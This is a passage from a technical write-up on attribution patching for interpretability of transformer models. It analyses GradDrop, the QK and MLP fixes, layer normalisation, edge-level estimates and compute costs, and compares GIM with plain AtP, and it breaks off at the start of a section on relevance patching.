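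### Three requirements, and how far the argument supports them

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for such a correction. Its score should not be much smaller than the AtP estimate, because that would create new false negatives. It should usually not be much larger either, because false positives slow down verification. However, it should be significantly larger for a node that suffers from cancellation. They use the path sum to argue for each requirement, but some of the arguments are stronger than others.

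**Not much smaller.** Let $K$ be the set of later layers that matter for the node. Dropping any layer outside $K$, other than the node's own, leaves the AtP estimate unchanged. The score is therefore at least

$$\frac{L-1-|K|}{L-1}\,\big|\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n)\big|.$$

With 36 layers, of which 5 matter, this is 86% of the AtP estimate. The inequality is proven, but it is useful only if $K$ is small. To argue that it is, Kramár and colleagues rely on the observation that most node effects are approximately independent of most layers, citing a 2016 study of residual networks by Veit, Wilber and Belongie.

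Late nodes don't need this assumption. A node in layer $m$ has $m-1$ layers before it, and dropping any of them leaves its estimate unchanged, so its score is at least $(m-1)/(L-1)$ of the AtP estimate. In a 36-layer model, this guarantees 83% for a node in layer 30 but only 3% for one in layer 2. A first-layer node whose only path went through every later layer would score zero. Real nodes are unlikely to behave like that, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

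**Not much larger.** Let $P$ be the sum of the absolute values of all the path estimates, $P = \sum_s |\hat I^{\,s}(n)|$. No dropped estimate can exceed $P$, so

$$\hat c_{\text{AtP+GD}}(n) \;\leq\; \frac{L-1-|K|}{L-1}\,\big|\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n)\big| + \frac{|K|}{L-1}\,P$$

for a single prompt pair. Rearranging this shows that the score can reach $\kappa$ times the AtP estimate only if $P$ is at least $1 + (L-1)(\kappa-1)/|K|$ times as large as that estimate. With 36 layers and 5 that matter, a threefold increase requires the paths to add up to at least 15 times their net total. Kramár and colleagues consider an increase of more than about threefold possible but generally unlikely. This is a judgement about real networks, which they do not test directly, because they did not measure how common false positives are.

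Ordinary compensation does little harm to GradDrop's estimates. Suppose later layers cancel 70%, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite, of a direct effect of 1.00, and AtP correctly estimates the total as 0.30. If all the compensation comes from one layer, GradDrop gives 0.44 with 6 layers and 0.32 with 36. The overestimate is large only when later layers cancel nearly all of the direct effect. Averaging over layers weakens the signal in deep models, but it also limits false positives.

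**Larger when there is cancellation.** Here the argument starts from a node whose direct effect is large and well estimated, while the AtP estimate of its total is close to zero. The indirect paths must then add up to something large. Dropping layer $\ell$ changes the estimate by the sum of the paths through that layer. Kramár and colleagues add up the sizes of these changes over all layers and call the ratio of this sum to the estimated indirect effect $\alpha$. They show that the score beats the AtP estimate whenever

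$$\alpha\,\big|\hat I^{\text{direct}}(n)\big| > (2|K|+\alpha)\,\big|\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n)\big|.$$

If every indirect path passes through only one later layer, $\alpha$ is provably at least 1, whether one layer carries the whole indirect effect or several share it. In the worked example, three layers contributing −0.333 each would produce the same score of 0.20.

GradDrop can still fail when paths run through more than one layer. Kramár and colleagues describe a very small $\alpha$ as "possible but intuitively unlikely", but it is easy to construct a case. Suppose the direct path contributes +1, the path through layer A −1, the path through layer B −1, and the path through both +1. The total is zero, and it stays zero if either A or B is dropped. This happens when either layer alone is enough to erase the node's contribution. If nonlinearities give the node a true effect of 0.1, GradDrop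 misses it just as AtP does. Backup heads show that transformers do contain this kind of redundancy. Dropping layers in pairs would expose the cancellation, but a 36-layer model has 630 pairs.

GradDrop also misses cancellation within a single layer. If one head in layer 20 passes on +1 of a node's effect and another head in the same layer passes on −0.999, dropping the layer removes both contributions. GradDrop exposes cancellation only between the direct path and later layers, or between different later layers.

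Kramár and colleagues do not treat their argument as a full proof, and say that support for the requirements ultimately comes from the experiments. In those experiments, GradDrop consistently reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

### The neurons it recovered in Pythia-12B

Neurons provide the clearest evidence, because the QK fix does not change their estimates and any improvement must come from GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues also ran the Barcelona and Beijing test on Pythia-12B's neurons, with and without GradDrop. With GradDrop, the largest false negatives of plain AtP ranked considerably higher.

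To check that cancellation was the cause, they computed each node's direct-effect ratio, the size of its direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means the indirect effect opposes the direct one and offsets most of it. The most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among nodes that have a direct effect, and 0 among all nodes.

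The first two numbers fit the explanation well. The indirect effect must offset at least 81% of the direct effect for a ratio of 5.35, and at least 92% for 12.2. The node in the worked example has a ratio of 10, which lies between these two and so is not unrealistically high. The example also suggests that in Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, GradDrop would give these two neurons scores of only about 15% and 35% of their true effects if the indirect paths were short and AtP's estimates were close to zero.

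The direct-effect ratio of 0 neither supports nor contradicts the explanation, because a node without a direct effect can still be affected by cancellation if its paths through different later layers offset each other. For example, if layer 20 contributes +1.00 and layer 25 an estimated −0.999, dropping either one reveals the other. GradDrop's success on this neuron suggests that something similar happened. The formal argument for the third requirement does not cover this case because it assumes a large direct effect.

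Three neurons on one prompt pair are a small sample, and we can infer little from a median about how many other nodes have high ratios. The result shows that the failure occurs in a real model and that GradDrop can repair it, but not how often it happens in other models. Zhang and colleagues later used AtP\* estimates to choose which neurons to patch in Gemma-2-9B, as a baseline for their own method.

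The direction of patching may matter too. On a set of prompts about two named people, Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* performed notably worse when they patched clean activations into the noise run, but had no satisfactory explanation.

Some published figures for AtP\* do not clearly test GradDrop. Zhang and Wang report that their reimplementation lowered the error on MLP neurons in Pythia-410M only from 35.2% to 33.8%. But they describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradients of components whose activation region changes under the patch, and they list AtP\* as requiring the same amount of computation as plain AtP, whereas layer-by-layer GradDrop would need 24 extra backward passes on that model. They also measure error in the estimated effect size, which GradDrop is not designed to reduce.

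### Backward passes and the combination with the QK fix

GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes on top of the one in plain AtP. It needs no extra forward passes if the activations stay in memory, because every backward pass uses the same clean run. Activation checkpointing, a common way to save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later, would make each backward pass repeat much of the forward computation.

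Reusing intermediate results reduces the number of backward passes to $(L+1)/2$. When the code drops layer $\ell$, the gradients above it are the same as in the ordinary backward pass, so the code recomputes gradients only for the $\ell-1$ layers below. Summed over all $\ell$, that is $L(L-1)/2$ layers, or $(L-1)/2$ full passes, and the ordinary pass adds one more.

A convenient way to organise this is a single sweep from the top layer to the bottom, carrying a batch of gradients. The batch starts with the ordinary gradient. At each layer, the code adds a copy of the ordinary gradient that skips the layer, while all the others pass through it as usual. For a node in layer $m$, the score on one prompt pair is then

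$$\frac{1}{L-1}\left[(m-1)\,\big|\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n)\big| + \sum_{\ell=m+1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|\right].$$

The first term covers the earlier layers, which all give the AtP estimate. The formula also shows that GradDrop changes nothing for nodes in the last layer.

The QK fix can run in the same sweep. The change in the attention weights does not depend on which layer the code drops, so the code computes it once and multiplies it by each new gradient. The code takes the absolute value after summing over the attention weights and, for a key, after summing over all the queries that attend to it. Taking it earlier would prevent genuine cancellation between attention weights and inflate the scores.

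Neither correction replaces the other. GradDrop deletes paths but doesn't improve the estimates for the paths that remain, so it does not correct the estimate for a neuron whose main effect passes through a saturated softmax in a later layer.

On a 36-layer model, GradDrop raises the total compute from about 4 forward passes to about 76, or to about 39 with reuse. With reuse, GradDrop therefore saves compute overall if it avoids more than about 35 patches during verification. A search for all the important neurons among millions can easily save that many, but patching only the top 20 nodes takes less compute than GradDrop itself. Kramár and colleagues' results also show this trade-off. AtP\* looked worse than AtP with the QK fix on a summary measure that gives much weight to the first few nodes, even though GradDrop helped to avoid false negatives further down the ranking.

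For edges between nodes, where each path out of a node gets its own score, Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out.

### Why averaging over prompts shrinks the benefit

A severe false negative requires the estimated positive and negative effects to cancel almost exactly, and effects that do so on one prompt pair usually won't on another. Suppose a node's direct effect is 1.00 on four prompt pairs, and AtP estimates the indirect effect as −0.999, −0.70, −1.20 and −0.85. The absolute values of the estimated totals are 0.001, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, which average 0.16. The node would be missed using only the first pair, but the other three keep it in the ranking. If the indirect effect goes through one layer of a 36-layer model, GradDrop raises the average only to 0.19.

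Kramár and colleagues found that the cancellation failure tends to depend on the particular prompt pair, so averaging over pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. They tested attention nodes on 120 pairs built from six names, with sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and neurons on 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". They recommend AtP\* for single prompt pairs, but plain AtP for neurons over a set of prompts. Both test sets follow fixed templates. The balance between paths probably varies more across unrelated prompts, so GradDrop would have even less to correct there.

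Kramár and colleagues measure the other type of cancellation, between a node's true effects on different prompt pairs, with a cancellation ratio,

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_{p} I_p(n)\right|}{\sum_{p}\left|I_p(n)\right|},$$

where $I_p(n)$ is the node's true effect on pair $p$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Effects of +1.0 and −0.4 give 0.57. GradDrop has no bearing on this, since it drops layers within each prompt pair and the signs of the true effects stay as they are.

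Averaging over prompts can also hide a node that matters on only one of them. Kramár and colleagues saw a few nodes that responded only to a particular name. An effect of 1.2 on one pair out of 120 adds 0.01 to the average, so neither AtP nor GradDrop will rank such a node highly over the whole set. Finding it requires analysing the prompt pairs separately, and GradDrop is then worth considering again.

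## Neurons, residual-stream nodes and edges

The accuracy of a gradient estimate, and the compute needed to correct it, depend on what the experimenter patches. MLP neurons need no counterpart of the QK fix if the experimenter patches them in the right place. Estimates for whole residual-stream vectors are affected by a nonlinearity that has little effect on those for smaller nodes. Edges, the connections between pairs of nodes, are so numerous that correcting their estimates can take far more compute than producing them.

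### Neurons

An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the pre-activation $z$, and passes on the post-activation $\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. Activation patching gives the same result for either one, because overwriting $z$ with its noise value $z'$ makes the neuron output $\phi(z')$ anyway. The gradient estimates differ. If $g$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, they are

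$$\hat I_{\text{pre}} = (z'-z)\,\phi'(z)\,g, \qquad \hat I_{\text{post}} = \big(\phi(z')-\phi(z)\big)\,g.$$

GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation $z$ is −3 on the clean prompt and 2 on the noise prompt. The neuron's output rises by 1.96. But the slope of GELU at −3 is −0.012, so the pre-activation estimate is based on a fall of 0.06. This change has the wrong sign and is over 30 times too small.

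Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function because this makes the metric closer to linear in the node. This adds no computation, since the two forward passes already produce $\phi(z)$ and $\phi(z')$. The QK fix follows the same logic.

Zhang and Wang instead patched GELU neurons before the activation function. The post-activation estimate would therefore avoid part of their 35.2% error for plain AtP on the neurons of Pythia-410M, but they don't report how much.

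### Whole residual-stream nodes

Patching the entire residual stream at one position can help show where in the model some information is located. Nanda expected attribution patching to be nearly exact for such patches close to the last layer, where little computation remains, but it did badly. He traced much of the problem to layer normalisation.

A transformer normalises the residual stream before each layer by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If we ignore the mean and some constants, this maps a vector $n$ to $n/|n|$. Making $n$ longer doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero in the direction of $n$. In directions perpendicular to $n$, the gradient is the same as if $n$ were divided by a constant equal to $|n|$.

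This is harmless for a small node such as a single head, because its output is usually almost at right angles to the rest of the stream, as most pairs of vectors are in a space with hundreds of dimensions. It matters when the whole stream is patched. Suppose the noise stream has the same length as the clean one and is at right angles to it. The patch replaces the clean vector with the noise vector, but the gradient doesn't capture the removal of the clean vector, so AtP predicts a normalised stream that contains both.

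As a remedy, Nanda suggests treating the layer normalisation denominator as a constant in the backward pass. In PyTorch, this requires a stop-gradient on the denominator. In TransformerLens, an interpretability library, the experimenter can overwrite the normalisation factor with its cached value. He considers this principled if the model doesn't use layer normalisation to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does.

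Kramár and colleagues analysed the idea geometrically in a toy model that consists of the normalisation step and nothing else. They measured the distance between the true normalised vector and each estimate of it. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the clean and noise vectors, and $\rho$ the length of the noise vector divided by that of the clean one. Their error formulas then simplify to

$$\epsilon_{\text{frozen}} = |\rho-1|, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{AtP}} = \sqrt{(1-c)^2 + (1-c^2)(\rho-1)^2}.$$

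Freezing the denominator gets the direction right and the length wrong. For positive $c$, comparing the two errors shows that freezing is better exactly when

$$|\rho - 1| < \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

If the cosine similarity is below one half, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so freezing helps unless the noise vector is more than twice as long as the clean one. Kramár and colleagues state the same result, with an exception for such unusual cases. If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, freezing often hurts. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, it helps only if the lengths differ by less than 11%, and at 0.99, by less than about 1%. With $c = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the error is 0.10 with freezing and 0.017 without.

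The comparison is between the whole streams entering the normalisation step before and after the patch. When the patched node is a single head or neuron, the two streams are nearly parallel, and Kramár and colleagues expect freezing to be generally unhelpful. For a whole-stream node, the experimenter can calculate $c$ and $\rho$ from the cached activations before deciding whether to freeze.

The one relevant experiment gives little reason to expect a large gain. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard deviation in every normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant while fine-tuning the model. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts in which the model has to identify the right name. Attribution patching's estimates were no better than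 in a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

Normalisation contributes no error in the altered model, so this result is roughly the best that correcting for normalisation could achieve. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit the method. However, the prompts in each pair differed only in their names, so many of the streams may have been nearly parallel, and the geometry implies that the correction would help little in that case. Prompts that differ more could give a different result.

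The same paper also indicates how much error a frozen denominator can introduce for small nodes. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct effect on the output while holding the final normalisation factor fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average direct effect. They measured that effect by deleting the head's output rather than replacing it, and did not test whether the ordinary gradient would have been more accurate.

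In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) freeze the denominator for another reason. They want to ignore how normalisation amplifies the remaining components when one disappears. This is one of three changes they make to the backward pass.

Often the simplest solution is to run activation patching on whole-stream nodes instead of estimating their effects, because there are few of them. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a 100-token prompt needs 4,800 forward passes. Nanda also got bad estimates for the output of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small. He thinks this layer works as an extension of the token embedding, which need not vary smoothly from one token to another, and freezing a denominator would not help with that.

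### The edge formula

Edge effects show which later components use a node's output, which the node's own effect doesn't show. To measure the effect of the edge from $n_1$ to $n_2$, the experimenter patches $n_1$ but lets only $n_2$ receive the change directly. The components between them keep their clean values, and the rest of the model runs with the altered $n_2$.

Measuring each edge takes a forward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* applied the gradient estimate to edges, and the formula is a dot product of two vectors in the residual stream:

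$$\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n_1 \to n_2) = \big(\Delta r_{n_1}\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{r_{n_2}}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\Delta r_{n_1}$ is the change that patching $n_1$ writes into the stream, and $\nabla_{r_{n_2}}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream as $n_2$ reads it. Nanda suggests imagining that $n_2$ has its own copy of the stream and differentiating with respect to that copy. In practice, the code takes the gradient on $n_2$ and backpropagates it through $n_2$'s input weights.

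An edge between layers can start at a head's output or an MLP node, and end at a head's query, key or value or at an MLP node. It can't start at a query, key or value, because these act only inside the head. One way to test the code is to check that the estimates for the edges into a node, including the edge from the token embedding, add up to the node's own AtP estimate. They should match apart from differences due to layer normalisation.

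On a task where a small model completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that estimated edge effects correlated only weakly with measured ones ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line implied that the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. For the outlying edges they examined, the metric levelled off as the patch moved towards the noise value, so the initial slope overstated the effect. Ranking edges by these estimates still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. It was better overall at this than ACDC, an older method that tests edges by actually patching them, though ACDC did better on one of the three tasks.

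They also warn against using the KL divergence from the clean output as the metric. It is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every estimate for both nodes and edges.

### Why the cost grows with the square

The two forward passes and one backward pass of plain AtP supply both vectors for every node. But each pair of nodes then needs its own dot product. With $N$ nodes per token position, $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, Kramár and colleagues count about

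$$d\,T\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)\frac{N^2}{2}$$

multiplications. Doubling the number of nodes quadruples the work, which for single nodes was negligible.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 Small at around 10,000 or more when the nodes are heads and whole MLP layers. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, which gives about 2.2 million edges between layers at each position. Its residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so the dot products for these edges take about as many multiplications as 2.3 forward passes, which is feasible. But if every neuron is a node, there are 46 billion edges between neurons alone at each position, and their dot products would take as many multiplications as roughly 48,000 forward passes.

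Most of that work is repeated, because with the normalisation factor frozen, the connection from one neuron to another is the same at every token, apart from division by that factor. The code can multiply the two neurons' weight vectors together once and then needs only one multiplication per edge and token. This reduces the 48,000 forward passes to about 30. However, the table of products for GPT-2 XL is 47 times as large as the MLP weights, or about 92 GB in a 16-bit format. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find only the largest estimates.

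### The MLP fix

Patching a neuron after its activation function avoids the error of approximating that function, because the neuron's noise value is in the cache. This doesn't work for an edge into the neuron, because patching the edge changes only one of the neuron's inputs and so gives an output that neither forward pass has produced.

Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of −3 on the clean prompt, and the edge from some earlier head would raise it by 4. The neuron's output would rise by 0.85, but the slope at −3 implies a fall of 0.05. The MLP fix of Kramár and colleagues estimates the change in the pre-activation linearly, recomputes the activation function, and only then uses the gradient:

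$$\hat I_{\text{MLP}}(n_1 \to n_2) = \big(\phi(z+\Delta z) - \phi(z)\big)\,g.$$

For neuron nodes, this fix adds no multiplications to the dot products, because the code calculates $\Delta z$ anyway. If a whole MLP layer is one node, the code must calculate $\Delta z$ for each neuron separately, so the compute for an edge into the layer can rise by a factor equal to the number of neurons, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. Edges from heads into attention nodes outnumber those from heads into MLP layers by 75 to 1 in that model, which limits the increase in total compute. Kramár and colleagues find that the fix adds substantially to the total for short prompts but barely matters for long ones, where the QK fix takes most of the compute.

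### The QK fix on edges

When an early head feeds a saturated query many layers later, the QK fix can correct the estimate for edges but does not for nodes. The edge version computes how the head's output would change that query, then recomputes the softmax.

Every source changes the query differently, whereas a patched query node has a single replacement value. For edges into a query, the code therefore has to compute new scores separately for each source, against every key the query can see, an average of $(T+1)/2$ keys. For edges into a key, it likewise has to compute new scores for each source, against the queries that read the key.

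The code can do this in two ways. It can carry the clean keys back into the residual stream and take one dot product of length $d$ for each. Or it can first convert the source's change into a change of the query, which has only $d_k$ dimensions, and compare that with the keys. The first way is cheaper for short prompts and the second for long ones. Choosing the cheaper one multiplies the cost of edges into queries and keys by

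$$\min\left(\frac{T+1}{2},\; d_k\Big(1+\frac{T+1}{2d}\Big)\right).$$

GPT-2 XL has $d_k = 64$. For a prompt of 20 tokens the two options are 10.5 and 64.4, so the factor is 10.5. For 1,000 tokens they are 500.5 and 84, so the factor is 84. The changeover comes at about 130 tokens. With heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, and without the MLP fix, the cost of all the edges is then:

| Method | Factor for edges into queries and keys | Total for all edges, in forward passes |
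|---|---|---|
| Plain AtP | 1 | 2.3 |
| QK fix, 20 tokens | 10.5 | about 17 |
| QK fix, 1,000 tokens | 84 | about 120 |

These totals count multiplications and ignore the exponentials in the softmax. Even the largest is tiny compared with the millions of forward passes needed to measure the edges one by one.

### Why the edge procedure leaves out GradDrop

With GradDrop, every edge needs a dot product with the gradient from each backward pass. Leaving out duplicate dot products, this multiplies the computation by $(L+1)/2$, or 24.5 for GPT-2 XL. Combining GradDrop with the QK fix increases computation by less than the product of their separate factors, because the sources' changes to the queries and keys don't depend on the dropped layer. On the 1,000-token prompt, adding GradDrop to the QK fix raises the factor for edges into queries and keys from 84 to about 555.

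Edges into neurons are an exception. The gradient on a neuron's output is a single number, so the code can average its absolute value over the dropped layers once and reuse the result for every source. GradDrop still takes a lot of compute overall because of the edges into queries and keys.

GradDrop is also less useful for edges, because edge estimates already show many of the cancelling paths separately. A node with a direct effect of +1.00 and an estimated effect of −0.999 through one later head has a near-zero AtP estimate. But its edges to the output and to that head both have large estimates, so an experimenter looking at edges will notice it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the QK and MLP fixes for edges, without GradDrop. They base this on the argument above and on formulas for the compute each version needs, not on measurements of how many important edges each version finds.

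Cancellation further downstream can still hide an edge. If the downstream effects of $n_2$ cancel, the edge from $n_1$ to $n_2$ gets a small estimate, because that estimate includes all of those effects. The edges out of $n_2$ will still have large estimates. So if a node has strong outgoing edges but weak incoming ones, the experimenter should measure some of the incoming edges by real patching before discarding them.

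## Changing the rules of the backward pass

The QK fix does not improve the estimate for an early head that acts through a saturated softmax many layers later. Another approach is to change the derivatives that the backward pass uses at certain operations, which alters the estimates for every earlier node. The cost stays at two forward passes and one backward pass. Two methods from 2025, GIM (gradient interaction modifications) and RelP (relevance patching), do this with different rules:

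| Operation | GIM | RelP, as tested |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Denominator held constant | Denominator held constant |
| Attention softmax | Derivative taken at temperature 2 | Ordinary derivative |
| Query × key, attention weight × value | Gradient halved at each product | Ordinary derivative |
| Gate × projection in gated MLPs | Gradient halved | Gradient halved |
| GELU and SiLU | Ordinary derivative | Output divided by input |

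### Attention self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of a network to compensate when an experimenter disables one of its components. It can involve several heads, as with the backup heads of GPT-2 Small. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) describes a form that happens inside a single softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose values carry the same information. If a patch lowers one token's score, the softmax shifts attention to the other, and the head's output hardly changes.

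The gradient is also close to zero in this situation. With $a_j$ for the attention weights and $g_j$ for the gradients on them, the derivative of the metric with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b), \qquad b = \sum_k a_k g_k.$$

If every token with a substantial weight has about the same $g_j$, their average $b$ has that value too, and the difference vanishes.

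Self-repair differs from saturation, where the near-zero gradient is wrong because a real patch can move the weight a long way. In self-repair the weights may both be 0.5, and the near-zero gradient is right because patching one of the scores also does very little. Judged against activation patching, the near-zero estimate is not a false negative, and the QK fix would give a small estimate too. Edin and colleagues want a larger estimate because the head depends on the two tokens together.

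For example, suppose three tokens have weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with gradients on those weights of 1, 1 and 0. If everything after the softmax is linear, lowering the scores of the first two tokens by 8 has these effects:

| Scores lowered | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two | −0.010 | −0.040 | −0.248 |
| Both | −0.958 | −0.079 | −0.496 |

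Raising the temperature brings the estimate much closer to the joint effect, but makes it 25 times too large for a single score.

To find out how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues looked for important attention patterns in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200 of them, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately, and the gradient at the raised temperature matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

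### What the raised temperature does to a saturated weight

A softmax with temperature $T$ divides all scores by $T$ before taking exponentials, so a higher temperature spreads the attention more evenly. GIM runs the forward pass as usual. In the backward pass, it recomputes the attention weights with $T = 2$ and uses them in the derivative formula above.

The exact derivative of $\text{softmax}(s/T)$ has an extra factor of $1/T$. The paper's algorithm recomputes the softmax and uses it to compute gradients, but doesn't specify whether to keep this factor. PyHealth, a software library with its own implementation of GIM, omits it to match the reference code of Edin and colleagues, according to its code comments.

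The raised temperature also helps with saturation, although that isn't its main purpose. In the earlier example, the logit of an attention weight falls from 6 to −2. If there is only one other token, a temperature of 2 halves the clean logit to 3, which raises the slope of the sigmoid from 0.0025 to 0.045. The predicted change in the weight is −0.361, or 41% of the true change of −0.878, compared with 2% for the ordinary gradient. Including the factor of $1/T$ would reduce the prediction to −0.181, or 21%.

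These percentages depend heavily on the number of other tokens. Raising the temperature gives each of them a larger share of the attention, so the more there are, the further the weight moves out of saturation. With the clean logit still at 6 and the remaining attention spread equally over ten other tokens, the prediction becomes −0.94, slightly more than the true change. With a hundred, it is −1.78, about twice the true change. But with one other token, a clean logit of 20 becomes 10, where the slope is still almost zero. The QK fix gets the change in the weight right in all these cases.

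Edin and colleagues chose $T = 2$ based on results from Gemma-2 2B and two datasets. When they later tried temperatures from 1 to 100, the best value varied with the model and dataset, and high temperatures made the results worse.

### Frozen normalisation and divided gradients

GIM holds the normalisation denominator constant to counter another form of self-repair, in which removing one component amplifies the rest. The geometry of frozen normalisation suggests that this rule may reduce accuracy when the patched node is a single head.

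Dividing gradients comes from earlier work on explaining transformers and is meant for products. Suppose a model multiplies 3 by 4, and a patch sets both numbers to zero. The product falls by 12, but the gradient method attributes −12 to each number, for a total of −24. Halving each gradient gives the right total. If the patch changes only one of the numbers, however, the ordinary gradient is already exact, and halving it gives −6 instead of −12.

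GIM halves the gradient at the product of attention weights and values, at the product of queries and keys, and at the gate in gated MLPs. A value goes through one of the attention products to reach the head's output, while a query or key goes through both. By default, *gim-explain*, the package Edin and colleagues published on PyPI, therefore multiplies value gradients by 0.5 and query and key gradients by 0.25.

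For a single patched key, this cancels most of the improvement from raising the temperature. In the example with one other token, the predicted change of −0.361 has the same effect on the final estimate as a change of −0.090, about 10% of the true change. Estimates for values also get worse. A head's output is linear in each value, so halving the gradient introduces an error where plain AtP has none. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a component affects one factor of a product more than the other.

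Anyone using GIM with a fused attention kernel has to replace or bypass the kernel's backward pass, since it uses the softmax at the ordinary temperature.

### GIM's results on circuits

The main evaluation of GIM uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method can find a circuit, a small set of edges that is enough to produce a behaviour. The method scores every edge. The benchmark then keeps the highest-ranked edges, replaces the values of all the others with values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A result of 1 means the circuit has the same preference as the full model.

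The benchmark repeats this for ten circuit sizes and summarises the results in two ways. CPR, where higher is better, is the average performance of the circuits. It can exceed 1 because leaving out edges that work against the right answer can make a circuit outperform the full model. CMD, where lower is better, is the average distance of the circuits' performance from 1, with edges ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

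GIM had a higher CPR than plain attribution patching on edges in all eleven combinations of model and task, averaging 2.13 against 0.93. The best version of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts and so needs more passes, scored 1.56. Average CMD was almost the same, at 0.07 for GIM and 0.08 for plain attribution patching. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive edges from negative ones, a distinction that CMD does not measure. They also consider CMD flawed because it penalises a method for finding edges with negative effects.

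It is less clear how much each of the three changes contributes. Edin and colleagues tested this on a different task, finding the input tokens that matter most for an answer. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with spaces and measured how much the output changed, for five models and six datasets. Leaving out the division of gradients made the result worse in all 30 combinations, often by a large amount. Leaving out the frozen normalisation made it worse in 22. Leaving out the raised temperature made it worse in only 17 and better in nine, and the differences were mostly small. So the raised temperature, the one change designed for attention self-repair, contributed the least, though this may not hold for other tasks. Adding any one of the changes to plain attribution patching gave small and inconsistent gains.

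They also compared GIM with their own version of the QK fix, layer by layer, on three small models. GIM did better in the early layers. In the middle and late layers, integrated gradients was slightly ahead of GIM.

### Why GIM does badly on single heads

Zhang and Wang tested GIM on a different question, which was how closely its estimates match the effect of really patching one attention head. In this test GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also counted how many of the true top five each method placed in its own top five:

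| Model and task | Error, plain AtP | Error, GIM | Top five found, plain AtP | Top five found, GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 30.6% | 77.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 71.4% | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 44.1% | 41.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |

The exception is the last row, where GIM reduced the error but still found slightly fewer of the right heads. The drop in the share of heads found also shows that the problem is not just one of scale, since dividing every estimate by the same number would not have changed the ranking.

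Both sets of results can be right because a circuit test changes thousands of edges at once, while a single-head test changes one head. If two edges carry the same information and either one is enough for the behaviour, patching each separately has no effect, so a method that measures single effects perfectly will rank both near the bottom. The circuit test then replaces both, and the behaviour breaks down. GIM gives redundant components higher scores, which helps keep them in the circuit but counts as an error in a test of single effects.

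The benchmark results for edge activation patching support this explanation. This method measures the effect of each edge by real patching, so its scores for single edges are exact. The table shows its CPR on the three combinations of model and task for which Edin and colleagues list a result:

| Method for scoring edges | GPT-2, choosing a name | Qwen-2.5, choosing a name | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
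|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Plain attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

On Qwen-2.5, GIM's approximate scores produced much better circuits than the exact effects of single edges did. On GPT-2 the two were about equal, so accurate single-edge effects sometimes lead to good circuits but don't guarantee them.

Zhang and Wang accept this distinction and do not conclude that GIM fails at its intended purpose. Edin and colleagues write that the causal question determines whether to estimate a joint or a single effect, and that GIM naively assumes a perturbation always affects all the interacting attention scores.

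Zhang and Wang describe their version of GIM as removing the self-repair term from the softmax derivative, and they mention neither the frozen normalisation nor the divided gradients. The published GIM keeps all the terms of the derivative and changes the weights in them. Zhang and Wang say they followed the public implementation, but the exact sizes of the errors may not carry over to the full method.

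GIM did better than plain attribution patching in one of the paper's own comparisons, lowering the error on attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. These figures appear to describe a typical head rather than the five most important ones. If so, GIM may improve the estimates for many minor heads while worsening those for the heads with the largest effects, which matter more when choosing which heads to verify.

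### Relevance patching

RelP keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

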